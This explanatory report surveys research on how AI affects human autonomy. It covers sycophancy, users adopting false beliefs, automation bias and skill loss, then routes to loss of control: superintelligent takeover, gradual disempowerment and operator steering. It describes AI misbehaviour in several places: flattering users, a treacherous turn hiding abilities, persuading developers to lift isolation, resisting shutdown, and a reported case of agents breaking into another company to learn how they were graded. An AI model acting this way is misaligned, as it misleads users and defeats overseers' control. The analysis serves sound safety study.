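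The rate varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. The overall average is therefore a poor guide for someone who mainly asks AI about their marriage.

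In the reality distortion cases, the AI most often agreed with what the user already suspected, and seldom started the problem by inventing something. The user then built on that agreement and asked for more, and most of these conversations escalated. In other cases, users asked whether a partner was abusive or manipulative, and the AI gave a confident verdict after hearing one side. Some users asked for complete romantic messages and sent them almost unchanged, following the AI's instructions about wording, emojis and how many hours to wait before replying.

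Some of the people who sent such messages soon regretted it, said "it wasn't me", and could try to put things right. But most of those who acted on conspiracy theories that the AI had confirmed went on believing them, even after losing money or damaging relationships. Their situation is closer to AI control of reality, though friends, doctors or later events might still change their minds.

### What users like, and what changed over time

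Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. The share was also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when there were signs of actual value judgement or action distortion, probably because many of these users had expressed regret.

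A company that trained a model directly on these ratings would therefore discourage the harm people notice and encourage the harm they don't. The pressure may be weaker in practice. The researchers took 360 requests written to invite disempowering replies and used a model of the kind that scores answers during training to rate up to 32 replies to each. Choosing the highest-scoring reply did not change the rate of disempowering replies much.

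In the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Personal subjects became more common, but that can't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months. A change caused only by new models should have appeared as soon as people began to use them.

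The increase might also come from changes in who leaves ratings. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering, and that users rated another 300 to complain about simple mistakes. If a better model stops making those mistakes, only 700 rated conversations remain, and the disempowering share rises from 2 per cent to nearly 3 per cent even though the number of disempowering conversations hasn't changed. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. The trend is a good reason to keep measuring, but it doesn't show that AI is disempowering a growing share of its users.

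### Flattery and quarrels

Reality distortion in these conversations most often came from the AI agreeing with the user, and experiments can test how such agreement affects people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong. In 51 per cent of cases, on average, the models told the writer they were not at fault.

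The forum's voters had also heard only one side, so the figure measures disagreement with a majority, not proven mistakes. But the models also endorsed actions such as deceiving people or behaving irresponsibly in 47 per cent of the cases where they took a clear position.

The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, participants imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a flattering or critical reply from an AI. In the second, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that was sycophantic or not. Afterwards they rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

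| Difference made by the sycophantic AI | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, which is the more realistic test. The effects hardly changed when the researchers controlled for personality, age and attitudes to AI, so flattery doesn't seem to work only on unusually vulnerable people. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may help explain the effect on repair.

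These experiments had no group that thought the matter over without an AI, so the results can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them more conciliatory. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions straight after the conversation, but didn't check who later apologised.

### Reports of delusions

The most alarming news reports about sycophancy describe isolated cases of psychosis or suicide among people who were using chatbots, and some writers now speak of "AI psychosis". Isolated cases aren't enough to establish how often this happens or whether the chatbot caused it.

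The conversations in *Who's in Charge?* help show how a chatbot could contribute. Some users described technical glitches or a colleague's behaviour as proof that relatives, criminals or intelligence services were watching them, and the AI replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Others claimed to be prophets or gods, and the AI agreed without suggesting that they see a professional. The transcripts record what the AI wrote, so they don't depend on anyone's memory, but they can't show whether the user was already ill or what would have happened without the chatbot.

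The best-known figure on frequency is an OpenAI estimate, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. The estimate includes users in crisis whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it, and any product with about 700 million users will have many who are seriously ill. It is close to the 0.076 per cent of Claude conversations with severe reality distortion potential, but the two are not directly comparable because the Claude figure is a share of conversations rather than people, and a conversation can distort reality without anyone being ill.

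According to the report, systematic studies are lacking and there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. Some research suggests that they may amplify delusions in people who are already vulnerable. Other studies suggest that vulnerable people use AI more heavily, which would link heavy use to illness even if chatbots did no harm. Chatbots designed for mental health care have brought small to moderate improvements in managing depression. It is plausible that general chatbots make some people's delusions worse, but nobody knows how many people are affected. To estimate the harm, researchers would have to follow chatbot users and similar people who don't use chatbots over time, and compare the two groups.

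### Accepting wrong answers

People can also be misled when they have no stake in the answer and want someone else to work it out. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Researchers documented it in aviation long before chatbots existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a recent experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when this took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

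Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied a stronger form of reliance on AI that they call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts the AI's whole answer with little scrutiny. By contrast, someone who uses a calculator for one step of a problem still decides what to calculate and whether the result makes sense.

Their three preregistered experiments, with 1,372 participants in all, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. Many people say at once that the pen costs 20p, but it costs 10p. Participants who had access to an AI assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o, could use it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

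In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles each. Those who had the assistant consulted it slightly more than half the time. When they did, they followed its correct answers in 93 per cent of cases and its wrong answers in 80 per cent.

The third experiment tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right.

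| Percentage of puzzles solved | Without AI | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Rewards and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected the AI's wrong answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but people still solved far more puzzles when the AI was right than when it was wrong. The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people who used the AI at least twice, the time limit cut the share of puzzles solved when the AI was wrong from 20 to 12 per cent.

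The 80 per cent figure overstates the AI's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway. The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the damage. Following the AI wasn't obviously foolish in the first experiment, where it was right about half the time and people with access to it solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles, slightly more than those without it. If they had behaved the same way with an assistant that was right only about 36 per cent of the time, they would still have matched the people without one. With rewards and feedback, people without the AI did better than in the first experiment, and that threshold rises to about 53 per cent.

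More worryingly, AI in the first experiment raised people's confidence more than their accuracy, which gives them less reason to check their answers. Participants with AI were 77 per cent confident in their answers on average, compared with 65 per cent for those without it, but their accuracy was only about 5 percentage points higher. People who received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. Similarly, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice makes people less likely to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and accuracy earns a reward.

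Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its mistakes, while those who enjoyed hard thinking or scored higher on an intelligence test were less likely to. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw called the experiments a "clean demonstration" and not a complete account of everyday AI use. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they also did not test whether a humanlike manner makes surrender more likely. In ordinary life, people can also choose when to ask, and they may learn that an assistant is good at recipes and bad at train times, whereas participants had no way to predict which puzzles it would get wrong.

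### Losing the skill to check

People can reject a wrong answer only if they can recognise it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors, three months after they began using AI, were about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without it. The study compared the doctors' performance before and after, so another change in those months, such as a different mix of patients, may explain the decline. It also can't show whether the doctors would recover the skill with practice.

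Learners may never acquire the skill in the first place. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI cut the time students spent on maths problems and reduced the knowledge they retained. The effect varied with age and supervision. Calculators and search engines had sped up maths work without the same loss, which the study attributes to students still having to do the reasoning themselves. The report also cites a survey of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower. This is weaker evidence, because people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more.

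Losing a skill matters when people need it to tell whether the AI is right. For example, a doctor who can no longer find tumours unaided is less able to notice that the software has missed one. But losing a skill is not always disempowering, as the GPS example shows.

### Why people keep using it

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily AI users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025. They asked participants to keep diaries, interviewed them and watched them at home and at work. Most often, participants reported feeling more able to shape their lives, the opposite of disempowerment. One man in Singapore, whose son is autistic, had not known what to ask the specialists. After using AI to learn about the condition, he felt able to judge their expertise and no longer felt out of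 control.

Mistakes rarely put these users off. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it told her several times that the work was nearly finished. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. A medical student who was given a false figure in investment advice said the mistake couldn't break his trust because he had never had any.

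People who rely on AI do not always trust it. Some users knew it was unreliable but used it because they thought they gained more than they lost. Many also worried about their own habits. One man caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself that he was getting dumb.

The study is good evidence about how daily users feel, but it can't show that their lives improved. The sample did not include people who had tried AI and given it up, and several of the researchers work for Google, which sells such systems. Beacock and colleagues warn that feeling greater agency may not bring lasting ability. In the puzzle experiments, confidence rose more than accuracy did, and something similar could happen over months of real use.

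The people who reported the largest gains tended to have the least stable lives. One woman with several jobs, who had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family, relied on a chatbot as her trainer, nutritionist and adviser. *Who's in Charge?* also found higher disempowerment potential in conversations with vulnerable users. AI may therefore most help and most harm people who have serious problems and few people to ask for advice, and taking the chatbot away would not make them less isolated.

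### What is known about autonomy, and for how long

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats autonomy as a person's ability to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them. It finds growing evidence that people rely too much on AI's answers in some tasks. The evidence that AI use weakens critical thinking is still early, and the effects depend on the person, the task and how they use the system.

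Some studies link heavy use of AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional relationships, to loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect. OpenAI's data suggest that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users may have a heightened emotional attachment to it, but this figure can't show whether the attachment replaces human company or makes up for a lack of it.

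Above all, researchers lack long-term data. Most studies cover a single session or a few months, and people have used today's chatbots for only a few years. *Who's in Charge?* cites two randomised trials of sustained use that found no clear long-term benefit to users' wellbeing. Companies hold most records of real conversations, so independent researchers can rarely follow the same users over time. Researchers also lack an agreed definition of autonomy in people's interactions with AI, which makes their results hard to compare.

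Without such data, researchers can't easily tell a temporary adjustment from a lasting change. A student who learns less in the first term with AI might learn to use it well by the third, or might reach adulthood without ever solving a hard problem alone. The report also considers whether many small losses of judgement could add up until people could no longer oversee AI in important parts of society. It calls this possibility highly speculative and notes that researchers have no good way to measure it.

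## How could control pass from people to AI systems, or to those who run them?

People might gradually lose their judgement until they can no longer oversee AI, but they could also lose control in other ways. A superintelligent system could seize power. Institutions could stop needing people and so stop responding to them. A company or government could use AI to steer everyone else.

Each route requires several steps and is only as convincing as the weakest of them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that every step needs its own argument. Good evidence that AI can break into computers, for example, isn't evidence that it would try to rule a country.

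### Takeover by a superintelligent system

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a takeover in four stages:

1. Researchers build an AI that still depends on them for its improvement.
2. The AI becomes better than they are at designing AI, and an intelligence explosion follows.
3. It plans how to achieve its goals, and hides the plan and its real abilities from anyone who might interfere.
4. Once nobody can stop it, it acts openly.

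Influence over people matters most in the third stage. If the developers have confined the system to an isolated computer, it could persuade them to connect it to the internet. It could also behave well while it was weak and act against them once it was strong, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Good behaviour in tests would therefore be poor evidence of what it would do later. In the last stage, the system might use weapons, take over political processes or bias the information people receive. Controlling what people believe is a means to power on this route, and the system might not need it after gaining power.

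Bostrom expects many intelligent systems to pursue resources and continued operation, because both would help with almost any final goal. For example, a system can't prove theorems or cure diseases after someone has switched it off. This idea, called the instrumental convergence thesis, is his reason for expecting a machine to seek power.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show mathematically that most possible goals give an AI system a reason to avoid being shut down. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a system can either let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, reaching the best one requires staying on in 90 per cent of cases. But developers don't choose goals at random, so the result may not hold for the goals that training produces.

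The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the argument that AI will take over into six claims. The first two are that by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI systems that act on their own, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that safe systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. The last three are that some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people, that they will end up disempowering all of humanity, and that this will be an existential catastrophe.

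The weakest step in the argument is from the claim that power is useful to AI systems to the claim that they would pursue total power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that most of the reasoning shows only that power would help many systems achieve their goals. It doesn't follow that they would pursue it, let alone that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad gives the example that more money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He finds that Turner's theorem doesn't justify the step from usefulness to pursuit either.

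Much therefore depends on how far a system's goals differ from what people want. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a much worse case, in which a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to test more treatments. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave moral reasons. He takes such answers as a sign that language models understand instructions too well to make that kind of mistake.

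The answer shows that the model knows what people would want, but not that an agent with real tools would act accordingly, just as people often do things they know are wrong. Thorstad's stronger argument is that the documented failures are small. In one, a simple agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Chan and colleagues cite a more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents acted outside their assigned scope in an incident that affected the company Hugging Face, but this is far from an attempt to rule humanity.

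An intelligence explosion would make dangerous goals harder to catch. Chan and colleagues argue that as AI takes over AI research, people lose the opportunity to find problems and the expertise to fix them. People could use other AI systems as overseers, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. A misaligned system that helped to train its successors could also pass its faults on to them.

People would have less time to respond, too. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and administer each dose of vaccine. Defenders would have a better chance in computer security, where both sides can move at machine speed.

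Chan and colleagues also give reasons the danger might be smaller. AI's gains might stay narrow for a long time, experiments and materials would still cause delays, and AI might speed up safety research as well. Weak oversight makes people less likely to notice a system's dangerous goals in time, though it doesn't create those goals.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose their influence without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue as follows:

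1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, largely because they depend on people's work and thinking.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute, and competition pushes institutions to use it.
3. Institutions that no longer depend on people respond to them less.
4. Losses in one area weaken people's resistance in the others, until they can't recover their influence.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also simply because institutions need them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

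In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers' pay accounts for about 60 per cent of national output. Businesses therefore mostly make what working people want to buy. If AI did the work, people would lose their wages. A company that required human approval for every decision would fall behind one that didn't, and people would have less reason to train for jobs that AI was about to take.

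People might still get richer. Suppose their spending makes up 70 per cent of the economy, then rises fivefold while the economy grows a hundredfold. They can buy five times as much, but their share falls to 3.5 per cent, and businesses have little reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

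Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems produced, recommended and even consumed most writing and art, an idea could spread while only harming people.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example of machines helping to preserve a cultural pattern. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney, which did little damage. Users and journalists wrote about it, their accounts entered the training data of later models, and even other companies' models could easily slip into the same behaviour. AI could also produce new propaganda and addictive entertainment too quickly for people to learn to resist them, as they slowly learned to do with spam.

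Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This need gave them a reason to educate their citizens and extend political rights, and it means soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. A government funded by taxes from AI companies that policed the streets with machines might also find its citizens easier to ignore. It could still hold elections, but politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean.

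Relying on these systems to keep each other in check, as people usually hope to do, makes people depend more on institutions that are themselves becoming less responsive. If people lose their wages, for instance, the government can tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. If the government restricted harmful AI-made culture, it would gain power over what voters read. Companies that had grown rich from AI could meanwhile spend money on lobbying and advertising against any limits.

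The argument is a forecast, and Kulveit and colleagues don't measure how far the process has gone. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. The rates in *Who's in Charge?* don't measure the process either, because they describe individual conversations rather than people's influence over society.

### Do ownership, votes and law protect people?

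*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that most people could lose power, but probably not everyone. When wages disappear, income goes to the people who own the machines, and they can have AI invest their money for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between cheap copies might push those wages down, and governments could tax the rest.

People with money would also still decide which culture was worth producing. Those who let AI exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly, and others would copy people who were doing well. Presidents and chief executives would keep their formal powers and could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose them. The essay therefore concludes that power would probably end up with a small group of people, unless the AI systems are misaligned. Its author guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely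 as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's answer to the point about ownership. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning the old sources of wealth didn't secure control of the new ones. AI advisers might help today's owners move their money in time, but the owners would then depend on those advisers to serve them faithfully.

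Ownership can also become a formality. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how much it collects or how the money is spent. In an interview with Wilbin, a guest imagined a small group of humans who legally owned a vast machine economy but produced nothing and decided nothing. It wasn't clear to the guest that anyone would respect their property rights, though losing them was "definitely not a foregone conclusion", since keeping humans alive would cost very little. But kings rarely gave up their power quietly. Charles I fought a civil war and was executed. The comparison shows that people can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but it's weaker evidence that they lose power without a fight.

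*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less. A vote changes something only if officials, police and soldiers act on the result. Today people do these jobs, and they have their own reasons to want the result respected.

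*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to examine whether people and AI would keep benefiting each other. The two sides divide a fixed stock of resources. AI makes the resources more productive, so people need fewer of them to live as well as before. If each unit becomes five times as productive when people use it, people need only 20 per cent of the stock, which leaves up to 80 per cent for the AI.

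The AI compares this with what it could achieve alone. If it could produce only half its full output without people, a deal can benefit both sides. If it could produce 90 per cent, it does better by keeping everything. For an AI that cares nothing for people, a deal that benefits both exists only if

θ < 1 − x

Here θ is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people. x is the share of resources that people must receive to live as well as before or to keep doing the work the AI needs from them, whichever is larger.

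The ability to do damage could also protect people. In the same example, if the AI no longer needed them, they would have to be able to reduce its output by more than 20 per cent. That gets harder as the output grows, because the same damage becomes a smaller fraction of it.

Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI will come to need people less. New kinds of work that only people can do might keep appearing, and an AI that cared about people would leave them more than this calculation suggests. But the model shows why a law or contract may not be enough by itself. If people can neither withhold anything the AI needs nor impose a serious penalty on it, only its own goals give it a reason to comply.

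Another objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition, but people who see a threat often organise against it, as opponents of American data centres have done. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of a technological singularity could set off a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity.

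Kulveit and colleagues reply that if some countries resist by giving up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, countries that don't may end up with the most powerful economies. This is a good reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but not to expect it to fail everywhere and permanently.

The last step in the argument, that people would lose control permanently, is the weakest. Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegating work to AI isn't disempowerment if people can still take the work back. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow process gives people time to understand the problem and respond. But they would have to act early, because the process gradually removes their means of responding.

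### Control by the people who run AI

Mohseni points out that if AI remains a tool, the other party in the bargain is whoever controls it. Companies give their chatbots standing instructions, called a system prompt, which users don't normally see. Whoever controls a chatbot can use a few lines of text there to change what it tells millions of people.

In February 2025 users discovered that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had made the change without asking, and the company reversed it. In May, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. According to xAI, somebody had made an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then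 began publishing Grok's system prompts.

Both changes were crude, and users soon noticed them. A slight slant would be harder to spot. The cases show how easily an operator can alter political answers, but not how many people changed their minds as a result.

Steering answers becomes control only through further steps:

1. A few companies or governments run the AI systems that most people rely on.
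2. They use those systems to influence people in their own interest.
3. Rivals, courts, journalists and officials fail to restrain them.
4. People can't find out what is happening, switch to another source or remove those responsible.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that powerful people could exploit users' trust in their AI "friends" to give each of them tailored disinformation. It suggests that if persuasive AI were everywhere, people's beliefs might depend almost entirely on which systems they used most. Whoever controlled those systems could also preserve outdated values. AI trained in the 1960s, for example, would have absorbed moral views that were common then but that most people now reject. All this assumes that people have few other influences, which may be true of lonely users or people in heavily censored countries but not of most people today.

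Chan and colleagues are more concerned with the third step. Laws, elections and rival powers would no longer restrain an actor that could vastly out-think and outperform everyone else. An intelligence explosion could turn a country's small lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who feared this might strike first. Inside a country, people with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. If machines also did the work of officials and soldiers, anyone who wanted to seize power would need help from fewer people.

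It's also the weakest step, because so many checks would have to fail together. Chan and colleagues note that competitors might soon obtain similar systems, and that AI might help defenders more than attackers in some fields. Fewer checks would have to fail in a country whose government already controls the press and the courts. Still, there is more evidence for the start of this route than for the start of the other two, since companies already run the most popular chatbots and people inside one company have changed its chatbot's political answers.

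The phrase "AI takes control" would describe such an outcome badly because it leaves out the people involved. Similarly, saying that Grok brought up South Africa is true but leaves out the person who changed its instructions. Jedlička objects more generally to technological determinism, which treats technology as the main force in history and plays down the people who develop, adopt or resist it. He borrows a comparison from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

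The same objection applies to parts of gradual disempowerment. When a council lets software decide who receives housing benefit, its members have made a choice, and voters can hold them responsible. Describing that choice as something AI did would excuse them. The objection is weaker where competition leaves each decision-maker little choice, or where a system acts against its operators' instructions, though somebody still chose to build and use it.

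### What people could no longer do

Most definitions of "loss of control" concern whether people can restrain an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) focuses instead on what people can still do, and defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook will still go hungry, so power over the fields isn't enough for control in this sense.

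On this view, control has four requirements. People must be able to choose their goals and change them later. They need a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting. They need enough capacity to deal with obstacles. And the people and systems that carry out the plan must have sufficiently compatible goals.

People can fail to meet any of these even if no AI system gains power. For example, faulty software could halt a city's food deliveries. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause a loss of control, and that one group can lose control while another keeps it. The table applies their definition to the three routes.

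| Route | What people could no longer do | Who could still set and achieve goals | Is an intelligence explosion necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a superintelligent system | Act effectively against the system | The system | Yes, in Bostrom's account |
| Gradual disempowerment | Get institutions to pursue the goals they choose | Perhaps a few owners and officials, perhaps nobody | No |
| Control by the people who run AI | Find out what is happening, choose goals free of hidden steering or remove those in charge | The people who run the AI | Not to steer users, but probably to overpower every rival |

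Gradual disempowerment differs from other ways people could lose control because perhaps nobody would choose it. Companies, governments and AI systems could each follow their own incentives and together produce this outcome. It might result from thousands of people each making a reasonable decision, such as replacing a slow department with fast software.

The takeover Bostrom describes requires an intelligence explosion because it depends on one system becoming far more capable than the others. If progress were steady, other systems of similar ability would probably exist, and people would have more time to discover a dangerous one. A group of AI systems might still take over without an explosion, but they would have to cooperate and avoid detection for much longer.

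Gradual disempowerment does not require a sudden jump in AI's abilities, though AI would eventually have to replace people in almost every kind of work. An intelligence explosion could speed this up and leave people less time to respond, which would weaken one of the best objections to the argument.

Slowing down recursive self-improvement, as Wang proposes, would therefore help most against a takeover, and would also make it harder for one country or company to gain a decisive lead. But it would do little to stop businesses from replacing staff with existing AI, and nothing to stop someone from editing a chatbot's instructions.

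## Would far greater intelligence be enough to control people?

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI might persuade the developers who have isolated it to connect it to the internet. This assumes that a mind far better than ours at science and planning would also be far better at getting people to do what it wants. That assumption links the singularity to AI control over human reality.

### Capability and power

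In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption that far greater intelligence would be enough to control people. By "normal" they mean that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that it will change society over decades, as earlier technologies did. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is trivial.

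Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the word "intelligence" and write about capability and power, with power meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another such tool, so the fair comparison is between AI acting alone and people with AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI alone to have little advantage over people who use it in most real work. Chess is an exception, because a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

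Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing. They argue that people will lose control only if growing capability gives AI systems power and the systems then use it against human interests. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly work on alignment, which means giving systems goals that suit people. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the systems from gaining so much power.

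Engineers already have many ways to keep a program under control. They can give it access only to what it needs, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible, or add a circuit breaker that halts it at a set threshold. Regulators introduced circuit breakers for share trading after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would either approve decisions without checking them or make a company too slow to compete.

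Such controls work better on actions than on influence. A bank can block or reverse a suspicious payment, but nobody knows what threshold would identify a chatbot that persuades too well, and a company can't undo a change in a customer's opinions. A system that could persuade its overseers might not have to break any technical limits, because it could get someone with the right access to lift them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that control is much more tractable "if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern".

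Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, because human persuaders are already close to the limit of what is possible. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI can out-persuade champion debaters and professional canvassers, but this doesn't refute the prediction. People give up nothing by agreeing with a policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted a test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate voluntarily.

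The result does weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that human slowness was irrelevant in most areas outside games such as chess. But the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, so speed appears to matter in written persuasion too.

### How quickly would AI reach people?

Even a superb method changes nothing until someone builds a product with it and people adopt that product. After Edison opened his first power station, electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society would change gradually even if AI methods improved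 at unlimited speed. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) notes that an intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life.

The AI Futures Project disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It also rejects the essay's claims that superintelligence is close to meaningless and that people can control AI without aligning it.

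Slow adoption offers less protection against influence, whoever is right about the economy. A hospital has to test new software, train its staff and satisfy regulators, but a person who wants advice about a divorce only has to open an app. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples also suggest that influence is harder to regulate. Self-driving car companies with poor safety records tended to lose out, because a crash is easy to trace to a product. Harm from social media feeds is much harder to trace, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that neither the market nor regulators dealt with it well. Harm from a chatbot that slowly changes its users' beliefs would also be hard to trace.

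### After the events of 2026

The 2025 essay allowed that recursive self-improvement might speed up AI methods without limit, but considered a gradual increase in automation more likely. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (July 2026) argued that the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He took that possibility seriously, but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

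In the same month, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe their response as a middle ground between the views of cybersecurity specialists and those of AI safety researchers, who have mostly treated such incidents as a crisis for alignment.

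The attack is awkward for their original essay, in which they expected most risks to come from deploying AI, not developing it. They argued that a system with dangerous habits would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. OpenAI's agents did misbehave during testing, but the test itself harmed another company, so early failures are a good safeguard only if they do little damage.

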